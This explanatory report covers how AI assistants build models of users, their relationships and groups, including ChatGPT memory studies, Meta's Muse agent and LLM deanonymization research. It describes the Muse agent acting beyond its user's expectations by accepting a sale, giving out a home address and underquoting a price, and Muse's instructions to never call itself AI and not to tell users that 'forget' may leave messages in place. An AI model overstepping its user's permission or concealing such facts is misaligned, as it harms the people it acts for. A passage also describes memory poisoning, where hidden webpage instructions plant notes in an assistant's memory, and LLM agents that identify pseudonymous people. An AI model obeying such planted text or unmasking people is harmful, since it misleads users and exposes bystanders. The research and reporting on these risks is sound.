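# AI systems that build detailed models of people, relationships and groups: uses, misuses and evidence

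## What is a detailed model of a person or group, and what makes it dual-use?

A user model is whatever a system stores or computes about a particular person to predict or serve that person. It can be as simple as a language setting, or it can hold years of messages, purchases and conversations, along with the conclusions software has drawn from them. AI assistants give better help when the model is detailed, but a stalker, an insurer or a police force could also use a detailed model. Most of the argument about these systems comes from this dual use.

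*User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) traces the idea of modeling users to the late 1970s and to Grundy, a program by the computer scientist Elaine Rich that suggested novels as a librarian might. Grundy matched each reader to stereotypes, meaning sets of traits that tend to go together, and revised them as the reader reacted. Under a later definition in the survey, stored information counts as a user model only if a system can derive an assumption about the user from it. For example, receipts that a supermarket keeps only for its accountants are not user models, but they become user models once the supermarket uses them to guess which households have a new baby.

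That guess is an inference, a fact derived about a person that the person did not state. Personalization means changing a system's output to fit what it knows or infers about one person, as when the supermarket sends those households coupons for diapers. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, describe an AI assistant that suggests restaurants near Chicago's Wicker Park to a user who mentions living there. Memory is information an AI assistant keeps from earlier conversations or connected accounts and uses in later conversations. Without it, that user would have to name the neighborhood again. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, dates OpenAI's first version of memory to February 2024 and those of Google, xAI and Anthropic to 2025. An agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such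 as sending messages or buying things, through accounts it can access. In the restaurant example, an agent could book a table as well as suggest where to eat.

Two older businesses, content recommendation and data brokerage, rely on the same kind of knowledge. A recommender system is software that selects and ranks content for each user by predicting that user's behavior, such as the rows of films on a streaming service's home screen. The EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, uses the term more broadly for any automated system that an online platform uses to suggest or order information, including search results. A data broker is a company that collects and sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship, such as a firm that buys location records from a weather app and resells them. California's statute also defines data brokers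 by this lack of a direct relationship, according to the state regulator's page, CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*.

Most user models are narrow. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cognitive Digital Twins* that a film recommender estimates little beyond taste, while a chatbot with memory can accumulate a record of someone's beliefs, emotional patterns, way of deciding and vulnerabilities. They call the most detailed kind of model a cognitive digital twin, a representation of one person's thinking that software keeps up to date and uses to predict the person, simulate their reactions or act in their name. They concede that the term is slightly speculative. Few existing products meet the full definition, though several kinds, from companion apps to clinical monitoring by phone, meet part of it.

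### What people gain

The most obvious benefit is that someone with a chronic illness, a complicated job or a custody arrangement does not have to explain the background every time. Advice can also stay consistent over time and across topics. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, a paper mostly about dangers, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) acknowledge that an assistant which carries information between work, shopping and personal matters can improve continuity. They also cite studies of AI companions in which users reported feeling less lonely for a while after a conversation.

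For some people with disabilities, the gain is larger. Sampson and Bogen mention users who ask for plain-language explanations and could get them every time if a system stored that preference. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that memory aids, communication aids and tools for navigating a care system may become practically necessary for taking part in work, education or health care, so that going without them would amount to exclusion. But Sampson and Bogen warn that a system might also use the stored preference for plain language to make assumptions about a user's abilities and steer the user away from better jobs.

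### Individuals, relationships and groups

A model of an individual covers preferences, habits and weak moments. The detailed form that Bonagiri and colleagues have in mind could include the arguments a person accepts when tired, the fears that move the person most and the relatives whose opinion counts. People have always known such things about one another, but a doctor, a sister and a manager each know only a part. Ireri observes that people rarely know someone across a whole lifetime, which limits any one person's influence. A lifelong, general-purpose assistant would remove that limit.

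A model of relationships records who matters to whom, who is in a dispute and who owes money. Some of this can be inferred without reading any messages. In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013) tried to identify the partners of about 1.3 million Facebook users, all of whom had declared a spouse or partner, from friendship links alone. Picking the friend with the most mutual friends worked 24.7% of the time. A better method was to look for a friend whose mutual friends with the user do not know one another. A husband knows some of his wife's colleagues, relatives and old classmates, and these groups usually have no other connection, whereas one of her colleagues mainly shares other colleagues with her. A refined version of this measure, which they call dispersion, found the partner 50.6% of the time, and 60.7% of the time for married users.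 Random guessing would have succeeded at most 2% of the time, since every user had at least 50 friends. The test assumed that each user had a partner; detecting whether someone has one is a separate problem.

Collective models describe how a group forms opinions, splits or acts together. The classic example is a university karate club of 34 members, which Wayne Zachary followed from 1970 to 1972 while a conflict between its administrator and its instructor split it in two. *An Information Flow Model for Conflict and Fission in Small Groups* (Zachary, 1977) treats the ties between members as channels that carry unequal amounts of information and sentiment, and finds the weakest set of channels whose removal would separate the two leaders. The resulting division placed all but one member on the side they joined. One club is weak evidence about political parties or workforces, but the prediction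 concerned the group and would not have come from any single member's profile. Bonagiri and colleagues expect institutions to want such forecasts, for example of whether employees will unionize or how a public will respond to a policy.

### Dual use, and a family dinner

According to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, EU export law defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, and also requires exporters to get permission to sell cybersurveillance tools that buyers are likely to use for internal repression. Writers on AI use the term more loosely, for any capability that serves both its intended beneficial purpose and a harmful one.

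Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant with access to her email and calendar to arrange a Sunday dinner for herself and seven relatives. The assistant needs everyone's diet, free evenings and address. It also needs to know who is not speaking to whom, because two of her brothers fell out over a loan and should not sit together.

| Fact | Stalker | Advertiser | Employer | Police agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
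| Diets | Little, beyond which restaurants to watch | Health products, baby goods, diet plans | Hints of illness, pregnancy or religion | Hints of religion |
| Calendars | When the target is alone or away | The days before a trip or an anniversary | Job interviews, clinic visits, union meetings | Who met whom, and when |
| Addresses | Where the target sleeps | Likely income, from the neighborhood | Distance from work, a planned move | Where to search or make an arrest |
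| Quarrels and the loan | Which relative might give the target away | An opening to sell credit | Little, unless relatives work there too | Who might inform on whom, and a possible motive |

Every entry comes from data the assistant needs to plan the dinner. Seven of the eight people don't use the assistant and are recorded only because someone else does. The assistant needs the facts for about a week, and for the seating plan it needs to know only to keep two of the guests apart, not about the loan. How long it keeps the facts, and how much of the background it keeps with them, matters a good deal to everyone in the right-hand columns.

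The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the same problem with airline bookings in *Opinion 1/15* (2017). Under a draft agreement, Canada would receive the booking records of all air passengers from the EU, analyze them automatically and keep them for up to five years. The court found that, taken together, such records can reveal a traveler's eating habits, state of health, finances and relationships. It accepted the transfer for border checks but objected to storing all passengers' records after they left Canada, even when the authorities had found no sign of risk. It held that the agreement could not go ahead in that form. The court thus judged the same records differently depending on how they would be used. Lawyers call the use of data for a purpose other than the original one secondary use.

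Bonagiri and colleagues base their argument on an invented patient, Diego, whose clinic simulates his likely reactions before changing his treatment. An insurer could use the same model to predict whether he will stick to the treatment and adjust his coverage, and a political campaign could use it to rehearse arguments on him. They conclude that regulators should treat dual use as "a default condition". That seems right for the dinner as well, because it is hard to think of a fact that only the host could use.

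### Collecting, inferring, acting

Risk can enter when a system collects data, when it infers something from the data and when someone acts on the result. Li and colleagues describe a similar sequence of observation, inference and influence. They note that an assistant, unlike a social media feed, can ask questions at the observation stage and so generate data through conversation. In the dinner case, the system collects data by reading the calendars. It might then infer that a cousin and her husband have separated because they no longer share any appointments. Someone could act on that inference by seating them apart, or by showing her advertisements for divorce lawyers.

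The middle step, when a clinician or manager starts to trust a claim about someone's mind, is easy to overlook because no one has acted on the claim yet. Bonagiri and colleagues place much of the danger there. A system might correctly predict that a patient will miss appointments but record the cause as low motivation when the patient has no reliable transport. If staff then treat the patient as uncooperative, the patient may withdraw, which seems to confirm the record. They add that accuracy does not remove the danger, because a correct model of someone's vulnerabilities is more dangerous than an incorrect one when used by a person who wants to exploit them.

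### Surveillance, manipulation and informational power

Surveillance is the systematic monitoring of people through data about them, whether by a government, a company or a relative. It long predates AI, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI sharply reduces the labor needed to do it at scale. A detective could always have interviewed eight relatives about a family quarrel, but would have done so only for a case that justified the hours.

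Manipulation needs a more careful definition, because assistants are supposed to influence people, for example when they give advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a belief or behavior. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons that the other person can examine. Manipulation gets around the person's reasoning by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, which deliberately causes false beliefs, is a form of manipulation. The study keeps coercion separate because it forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging because it changes how the options are arranged.

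When the assistant truthfully tells a reluctant brother that his mother hopes both sons will come, it gives him a reason he can check. It manipulates him if it holds the message until late at night, because his past replies show that he gives in when tired, and does not mention that the restaurant pays a commission per guest. Real cases are harder to classify, since choosing a good moment to write is also ordinary courtesy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

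They also differ over when the harm occurs. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation is always harmful as a process, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation, and that it does further harm if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The late-night message would be harmful under the researchers' definition, but the Act's ban very probably wouldn't cover it.

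Informational power is the ability to affect what others do or get by knowing more about them than they know about you. The worry is that a few companies or governments will accumulate most of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this concentration could reinforce itself, because models that predict and persuade improve with more data about individuals, which gives whoever runs them a reason to gather more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), however, argues that concentration alone is not enough to show that catastrophe or permanent loss of control will follow, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

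### Misuse, and harm that nobody intends

Expert definitions of these risks often assume that someone intends harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured poll of 272 experts, groups disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale into one category, defined by the aim of manipulating politics, opinion or behavior. That definition covers an outsider who breaks into the host's assistant, such as an ex-partner who guesses her password. It also covers an outsider who builds a separate model of her from purchased data and other people's records, without using her assistant. Bonagiri and colleagues call this separate model a shadow twin, and safeguards inside the assistant cannot prevent it.

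Misuse by the holder involves no technical failure. The company that runs the assistant, or an agency with lawful access to its records, uses the model as designed, but for a purpose the family would reject.

The system's objective can also cause harm without any such decision. Li and colleagues point out that ranking systems and engagement targets can shape what people see and do even when nobody wants a bad outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites multiple studies in which AI products that developers had optimized for engagement, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. If the dinner assistant's developer rewards it for long conversations, and the host writes more when she is upset about her brothers, the assistant may learn to keep bringing them up. A stronger password would keep the ex-partner out but wouldn't change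 that incentive.

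## How do AI assistants build models of their users?

The dinner assistant could keep bringing up the host's brothers only if a record of their quarrel was saved between conversations. A language model, the program that writes an assistant's replies, does not save such a record by itself. Developers train it on a very large body of text and then run the same model for everyone. Almost everything an assistant seems to remember is text that other software saves and later adds to the model's input.

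### From a remark to a record

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him write a birthday message and adds, "my sister and I fell out over the loan". The remark goes into the context window, the text that a model can process at one time. The window also holds the rest of the conversation, any files he has attached and the developer's instructions, which users normally don't see. The model can then use the remark to suggest a warmer opening and drop the joke about money. Unless the system saves the remark, it won't affect his next conversation.

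The simplest way for an assistant to save what a user tells it is as a stored fact. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT does this with an internal tool named bio, which adds, changes or deletes short notes about the user. If a user mentions a quarrel with his sister, the note might read "User is in a dispute with his sister over a loan", and the software would include it in the context window of later conversations. When he later asks how to divide up their late father's furniture, the model can take the quarrel into account and suggest bringing in a neutral third person. The note does not record who lent money to whom, because he never said, so the model may guess incorrectly.

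Some systems keep whole transcripts and search them when a new question comes in. The transcript contains the remark exactly as he wrote it, along with everything else he wrote that evening. A search for the word "loan" would find the remark. Searching by meaning requires a separate model that turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and is near 0 when they have little in common. A question about awkward relatives at Christmas shares no words with the remark but could still retrieve it.

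A profile summary moves further from his words. The software has a model rewrite the summary on a schedule, using the old version and recent activity. The remark might become "Has strained family relationships and worries about money", although he mentioned only one relative and did not say he was short of money. The next rewrite starts from this summary, so the mistake can outlast the conversation it came from. Users may also have less control over a summary than over a note. Atlassian's *What is Rovo memory management?* describes a workplace assistant that has both. Users can delete the instructions they have given it, but they can only suggest changes to the summary it builds from their activity in Atlassian's products.

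Connected accounts add facts that he never typed. If he lets the assistant read his email and bank records, it can find the transfer from his sister, her messages asking about repayment and the date he stopped replying. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press story (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in the whole transaction history in under a second. Withdrawing access later does not take back what the agent has already read. The inbox also contains his sister's messages, which she never agreed to let an assistant read.

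Tuning on feedback changes the model itself. When users rate replies, the developer can adjust the model's internal numbers to make the kind they prefer more likely. Companies usually pool many users' ratings to train one shared model, so the man's thumbs-up for a gentle answer about his sister would make the model very slightly gentler with everybody. A developer could tune a separate copy for him, but a stored note such as "prefers gentle advice about family" has much the same effect and costs far less. He can also read and delete the note, whereas nobody can pick out the same preference among a tuned model's internal numbers.

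### What ChatGPT stored about 80 people

Dash and colleagues analyzed ChatGPT histories that 80 users had requested from OpenAI and donated. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited regular users through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and each of the 80 had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. ChatGPT had stored facts about 65 of them, in a total of 2,050 entries. The conversations that produced those entries contained 22,971 prompts, or about eleven per entry.

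The researchers detected user requests for only 84 of the entries, or 4%, and ChatGPT created the rest without a detected request. They searched for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", so they would have missed a request like "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". They may also have missed requests in other languages, since most participants lived in Europe. The true share of requested entries could be a few points higher, but it would still be small unless the search missed hundreds of requests. This doesn't break OpenAI's published rules, which allow ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked.

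The study found personal data in 28% of entries, a category that covers ordinary identifying details such as names, addresses and economic circumstances. Data in the special categories to which the GDPR gives extra protection, including health, sex life, religion and political opinions, appeared in 7% of entries. The shares of people are much higher, because a person is counted if even one of their entries contains such data.

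| Content of the entry | Share of 2,050 entries | Share of the 65 people with entries |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

Health was by far the most common special category. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asks. The study counted 151 special-category entries, so even if all 84 entries that users requested were among them, ChatGPT stored at least 67 without a detected request. These counts are rough because another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, labeled the entries, and two of the researchers who checked 100 by hand agreed with it only 73% of the time on average. A lawyer might also put the 28% far higher, since the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and every entry belongs to someone's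 account.

The labels for psychological information were more reliable, with 93% agreement. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, much more often than intentions, emotions or beliefs. One example in the paper is a note that a user fears failure, especially in big career decisions. Dash and colleagues contrast this with advertising platforms, which can work with broad interest categories. An assistant that has to stay coherent over months needs to know what a person is trying to achieve, which is also the information a salesperson or blackmailer would most want.

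Most entries were faithful to what people had written. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings probably arose because the judge could not see files that users had uploaded. Others reflected small leaps, such as when a participant asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. The paper also reports that 84% of entries are directly grounded in the user's words, but this figure is actually the average share of an entry's words that appear somewhere in the user's history. Common words will appear in any long history, so the judge's ratings are better evidence.

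The researchers then tested how much ChatGPT had left out. They had open models, whose weights anyone can download, imitate its note-taking. They tuned some copies on about 87 examples from five users and gave others ten examples in the context window. The resulting notes were about 60% similar to ChatGPT's. Next they ran the models on every prompt, including those from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. To measure how much was new, they found the original note most similar to each new note by cosine similarity, averaged these scores and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 0 would mean the new notes added nothing. The new notes scored 0.41 to 0.46, while the original notes scored about 0.1 when compared with the new ones. The share of notes containing personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

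So a company could derive more from the same conversations than the visible list of memories shows, and it would not need a frontier model to do so. The paper proposes a tool that rewrites a prompt before the user sends it, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about ways to quit. In a test on about 36 prompts, the researchers judged nearly all the rewritten prompts more private and found that the answers stayed useful for 87% to 91% of them. The sample of users was small and came almost entirely from the US and Europe. The study also covered only notes written through the bio tool, not the broader profiles that newer agents keep.

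### Inside Meta's Muse

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in the US in September 2026, is the best-documented of these newer systems, because users can open the files that hold its notes and instructions. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) is based on a reading of those instructions. TIME put the number of users at 4 million in early October. Two weeks later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, though not all of them will be regular users (CNA, "Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy", October 2026). Meta brought Muse to the EU in December (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026).

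Every hour, Muse updates its pages on the user and on people the user has mentioned in chats, messages and emails that it has read. Each contact's page covers how they met the user, what the two have in common and what they have argued about, along with alliances and tensions in the wider group. Contacts get a page even if they don't use Muse. If the man with the loan used it, his sister's page would probably record the quarrel, and their mother's page might record whose side she took.

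The instructions also direct Muse to infer users' unstated goals. Muse analyzes each day's conversations overnight and tracks which nudges, or suggestions to do something, get a response. TIME quotes an example from one of Muse's prompts, about a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 PM. From the loan remark and a few unsent drafts, Muse might infer that the man wants to make peace with his sister and suggest late one evening that he call her. He might be grateful for the suggestion, but a lender with the same notes would know when to offer him a loan to pay her back.

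A Meta spokesperson did not dispute these findings, so they are fairly solid evidence of what Meta designed Muse to do, but weaker evidence of what it does in practice. The 10 PM line is an example from a prompt and describes no known person, and the instructions don't show how often Muse's guesses about unspoken goals are right. A good human assistant would also notice a client's feuds and moods, but works for only one client or a few and does not pass on lessons to a company that serves millions.

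Other instructions ask Muse to strengthen its relationship with the user by picking up inside jokes and memorable phrases. One line reads, "You are becoming someone." In voice mode, Muse must never call itself AI. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that users can name their agent and give it an avatar. People tend to confide more in someone they feel close to, so these choices may well give Muse more to record.

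### Meta's replies

A Meta spokesperson defended the assistant's memory to TIME, saying that Muse remembers information about others that the user has chosen to share so that it can be a helpful assistant. In one example from Meta's launch statement (2026), Muse suggests a menu and recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out the invitations.

Meta's main technical safeguard is to isolate each user's Muse on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that other users' agents cannot reach. A second agent on the same machine, called the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. This isolation depends on the software that enforces it, and *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reported a flaw that could have let a user reach sensitive internal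 Meta databases. The case doesn't show that anyone's data leaked, and Meta fixed the flaw shortly before the public launch, after which millions of people began to rely on the isolation.

Meta also states that it does not share Muse conversations or the data on a user's machine with its advertising systems. That would be a break with its older products. For example, the separate Meta AI chatbot personalizes its replies partly from age, gender and the posts and ads a person has interacted with, according to a Meta help page. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) explains that the company sells subscriptions to heavy users of Muse and expects to earn a small fee on transactions. This gives Meta less reason to use the notes for targeting ads, but it also gives Meta a reason to want users to buy things through Muse. Fried also found that Meta can train its models on Muse conversations unless the user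 opts out.

Some information still leaves the isolated machines. Under Muse's instructions, agents on many machines share lessons with one another after removing names and other identifying details. The spokesperson told TIME that Meta uses these lessons to improve the product and does not pass them directly between machines. Removing names protects people's identities but does little to limit the informational power Meta gains from the pooled lessons. Suppose one lesson is that people in a family quarrel respond best to a suggestion framed as the other person's wish. Nobody could trace it to the man or his sister, but Meta would still have learned something about how to influence people in his position and could apply it to every user.

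Users can inspect and export the files, and Meta presents this unusual openness as deliberate. Outsiders would know much less about Muse without it, but TIME doubts that most users know the files exist. Users can also tell Muse to "forget" something it has learned. This may not erase the message in which they mentioned it, and Muse is instructed not to point that out. A man who asked Muse to forget the loan could reasonably believe that his remark was gone when it might still be in his chat history.

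At launch, Meta promised an encrypted version for later in 2026, with a key held only by the user so that the company could not read the data. This version was not yet available when TIME published its findings on October 6. Until a user has it, the separation between Muse's notes and the rest of Meta depends on Meta's policy and engineering.

### Dots, Gemini and Claude

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, also run on dedicated cloud computers. They can work inside ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, and they keep working when the user isn't looking. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse..." (Fortune, December 2026). A user can stop Dots and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but Grantham-Philips notes that this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. Users can ask OpenAI to send them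 a copy of their personal information, correct it or delete it, though their rights depend on where they live. If the man had told ChatGPT about the loan and then turned sharing off, a Dot that had already received the note could still have it.

Google and Anthropic limit their assistants' use of personal information in different ways. In August 2025 Google let Gemini learn from past chats by default and added temporary chats that are not used for personalization. In January 2026 it began offering to connect Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, with the connection off until the user turns it on. Anthropic introduced memory for Claude in September 2025, first for teams at work. Users can read and edit Claude's memory summary. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, so a remark about a family loan in one project should not appear in a sales report in another.

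These are the companies' own descriptions, and practice can differ from them. OpenAI's documentation also ruled out storing sensitive details unless asked to, but Dash and colleagues found such details in the memories of more than half the people who had any saved memories.

### When outsiders write to the memory

Strangers can also add to the record if the assistant reads web pages or email. A language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. Text on a page that looks like an instruction can lead it to do something the user never asked for. If the instruction is to save a note, the effect lasts after the user closes the page. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

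In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies had added "Summarize with AI" buttons to their websites, which opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asked for a summary, but a hidden part also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These buttons show that ordinary businesses, and not only criminals, have tried to plant entries in the memories of other people's assistants. They do not show how many assistants complied, and developers can block known patterns.

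If the man clicks such a button on a lender's website, the assistant may recommend that lender weeks later, when he asks how he could pay his sister back. He would have no reason to connect the advice with the button. A gatekeeper like Muse's Sentinel, which checks what leaves the machine, might not catch this, because a false note can distort advice without sending anything out. He might discover the note if he reads through the stored notes and realizes it didn't come from him.

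### The home-address incident

An agent can also do harm with accurate information. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Grantham-Philips reports, a stranger was standing outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted the buyer's offer, given out Robb's home address for the pickup and, when the buyer arrived, sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there.

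According to an updated version of the same story, Robb had included his address in a template for replies to buyers, so it had not leaked and Muse had not inferred it. He had also chosen "always allow" when he gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, but he assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or revealing where he lived. Meta's launch statement describes this kind of check before sensitive actions, such as sending an email, but the broad permission seems to have removed it. The Sentinel presumably approved the message too, since Meta says it screens everything Muse sends.

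A buyer needs a pickup address at some point, so Muse could not have done the job under a rule against ever sharing it. But Muse lacked a way to determine when to share it and whose agreement it needed. It made a clearer mistake with another item, apparently suggesting that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the pricing error without further comment. Robb and the buyer made amends. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he would consider using it again. One reviewer's experience is weak evidence of how common such failures are, but Robb pointed out that the same visit could have gone much worse for someone more vulnerable.

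Users and companies can also disagree about whether the user gave permission. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac, including private messages, though he had not granted it access. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the feature is opt-in and requires the user to enable two separate settings. Aten maintains that he did not enable them. In early October, Apple announced new controls for macOS, citing agents that access mail, messages and browsing history without users' full knowledge.

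## What can AI work out about a person from scattered text?

A personal agent learns about its user from the mail and accounts it can open. Outsiders without that access can still read a person's public posts, and with a language model's help they can often infer facts the person never stated, sometimes including their name. Deanonymization means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a real identity or to another account of the same person.

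Suppose the sister from the loan quarrel describes it on a forum under a made-up name. Over two years she also mentions that she lives in Leeds, works as a veterinary nurse, sings in a choir and has twins. Leeds has about 800,000 residents. If one in 4,000 is a veterinary nurse, 200 people fit. If one in 50 of those sings in a choir, four are left, and if one in 40 has twins, the expected number of matches falls to 0.1. These proportions are guesses, but anyone who fits all four facts is very likely to be her. The multiplication assumes that the facts are unrelated. Learning that she likes dogs would hardly narrow the search, because most veterinary nurses do. To identify her by name, the searcher also needs a public source that links a name to some of these facts, such as the choir's website.

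### From birth dates to Reddit comments

According to Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found in 2000 that 87% of the US population probably had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The share is high because an average ZIP code has about 25,000 residents, while a lifespan of 78 years contains about 28,500 possible birth dates, or 57,000 combinations of birth date and sex. If birth dates were spread evenly, roughly 64% of residents would have a unique combination. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* repeated Sweeney's analysis with the 2000 census and got 63%.

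A unique combination of facts must still be linked to a name. In 2013 Sweeney tried to do this for volunteers in a genetics project, about 579 of whom had given all three facts. She named 241 of them, or 42%, using voter rolls and other public records, and 97% of the names were right, according to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013).

People's tastes can identify them as well as their birth dates can. Netflix once published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew two to eight of a subscriber's ratings could often find their full record, even if the rating dates were off by two weeks and some of the ratings were wrong. This works because almost everyone has rated some obscure films, and hardly anyone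 else has rated the same ones. Narayanan and Shmatikov used ratings posted on the Internet Movie Database to find some of the posters' Netflix records, which revealed their apparent political preferences.

*Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel reduced a table of 55,000 things that Facebook users could "like" to 100 underlying patterns, then used those patterns to predict characteristics of the users. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in income. That would help an advertiser sort a million people into richer and poorer groups, but it gives a poor estimate of any one person's income.

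Language models made this kind of prediction possible from ordinary writing, without a table of likes or a specially trained program. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes of each person, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 85.5% right on its first guess. In one example, a commenter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

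The researchers had labeled the profiles themselves, and they could see which forums each comment came from and look things up. So the 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers, and a model that repeated a reader's mistake counted as right. Accuracy ranged from 98% for sex to 63% for income. The models cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers and worked 240 times as fast. After a commercial tool deleted places, names, dates and similar details from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

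Staab and colleagues also had GPT-4 play a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out simulated users' location, age and sex. It guessed 59% of these facts correctly, although the users had instructions not to reveal them. A chatbot can therefore ask questions that draw out clues, as well as use what a person has already written.

### Naming 338 people

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could go beyond inferring attributes and identify the real person behind a pseudonymous account. The researchers collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. A language model summarized each user's posts, removing names, web addresses and account names but keeping employers, cities and interests. The researchers then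 gave each summary to an AI agent with web search and asked it to identify the person.

Of 338 people, the agent named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for 86. (The printed counts add up to 337, one short.) Its precision, the share of its identifications that were right, was 226/251, or 90%. Its recall, the share of all the people that it identified correctly, was 226/338, or 67%. Recall matters to pseudonymous users because it is their chance of being found. Precision matters more to bystanders, since an agent with low precision often names the wrong person.

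Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so the whole set cost $338 to $1,352, or about $1.50 to $6 for each correct name.

| People sought | Number | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% | 67% |
| Reddit users in academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% | 52% |
| Reddit users in a career forum | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 25% |
| Scientists in redacted interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% | 27% |

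Recall was much lower in the career forum, probably because many of its users discussed software jobs in general terms without naming employers or projects.

Of the people in the table, only the scientists had their records redacted for publication. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, matched 6 of 24 interviews to specific publications, for less than $0.50 and in about four minutes each. Lermen and colleagues later tried 33 interviews. Their agent gave answers for 11, and they judged 9 of those to be correct. Neither result is certain, because no list of the interviewees' names is public and the researchers had to check the matches by hand.

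Some interviewees had criticized colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. Anthropic told Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But in the part of the study with general workers, the interviewer's script included a promise that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them, so anyone who heard it could reasonably have expected the redaction to protect their identity.

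### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study because nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second, four-stage system that searches two fixed sets of profiles for pairs that belong to the same person.

1. *Extract.* A language model turns each person's posts into a short summary of work, interests, places and other personal details.
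2. *Search.* The software converts the summaries into embeddings, the lists of numbers that allow a search by meaning, and picks out the candidates most similar to the person sought.
3. *Reason.* A language model compares this shortlist with the person and chooses the best match or none. In some of the tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. *Calibrate.* The system scores its confidence in each match and reports only those above a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer wrong names but also misses more people.

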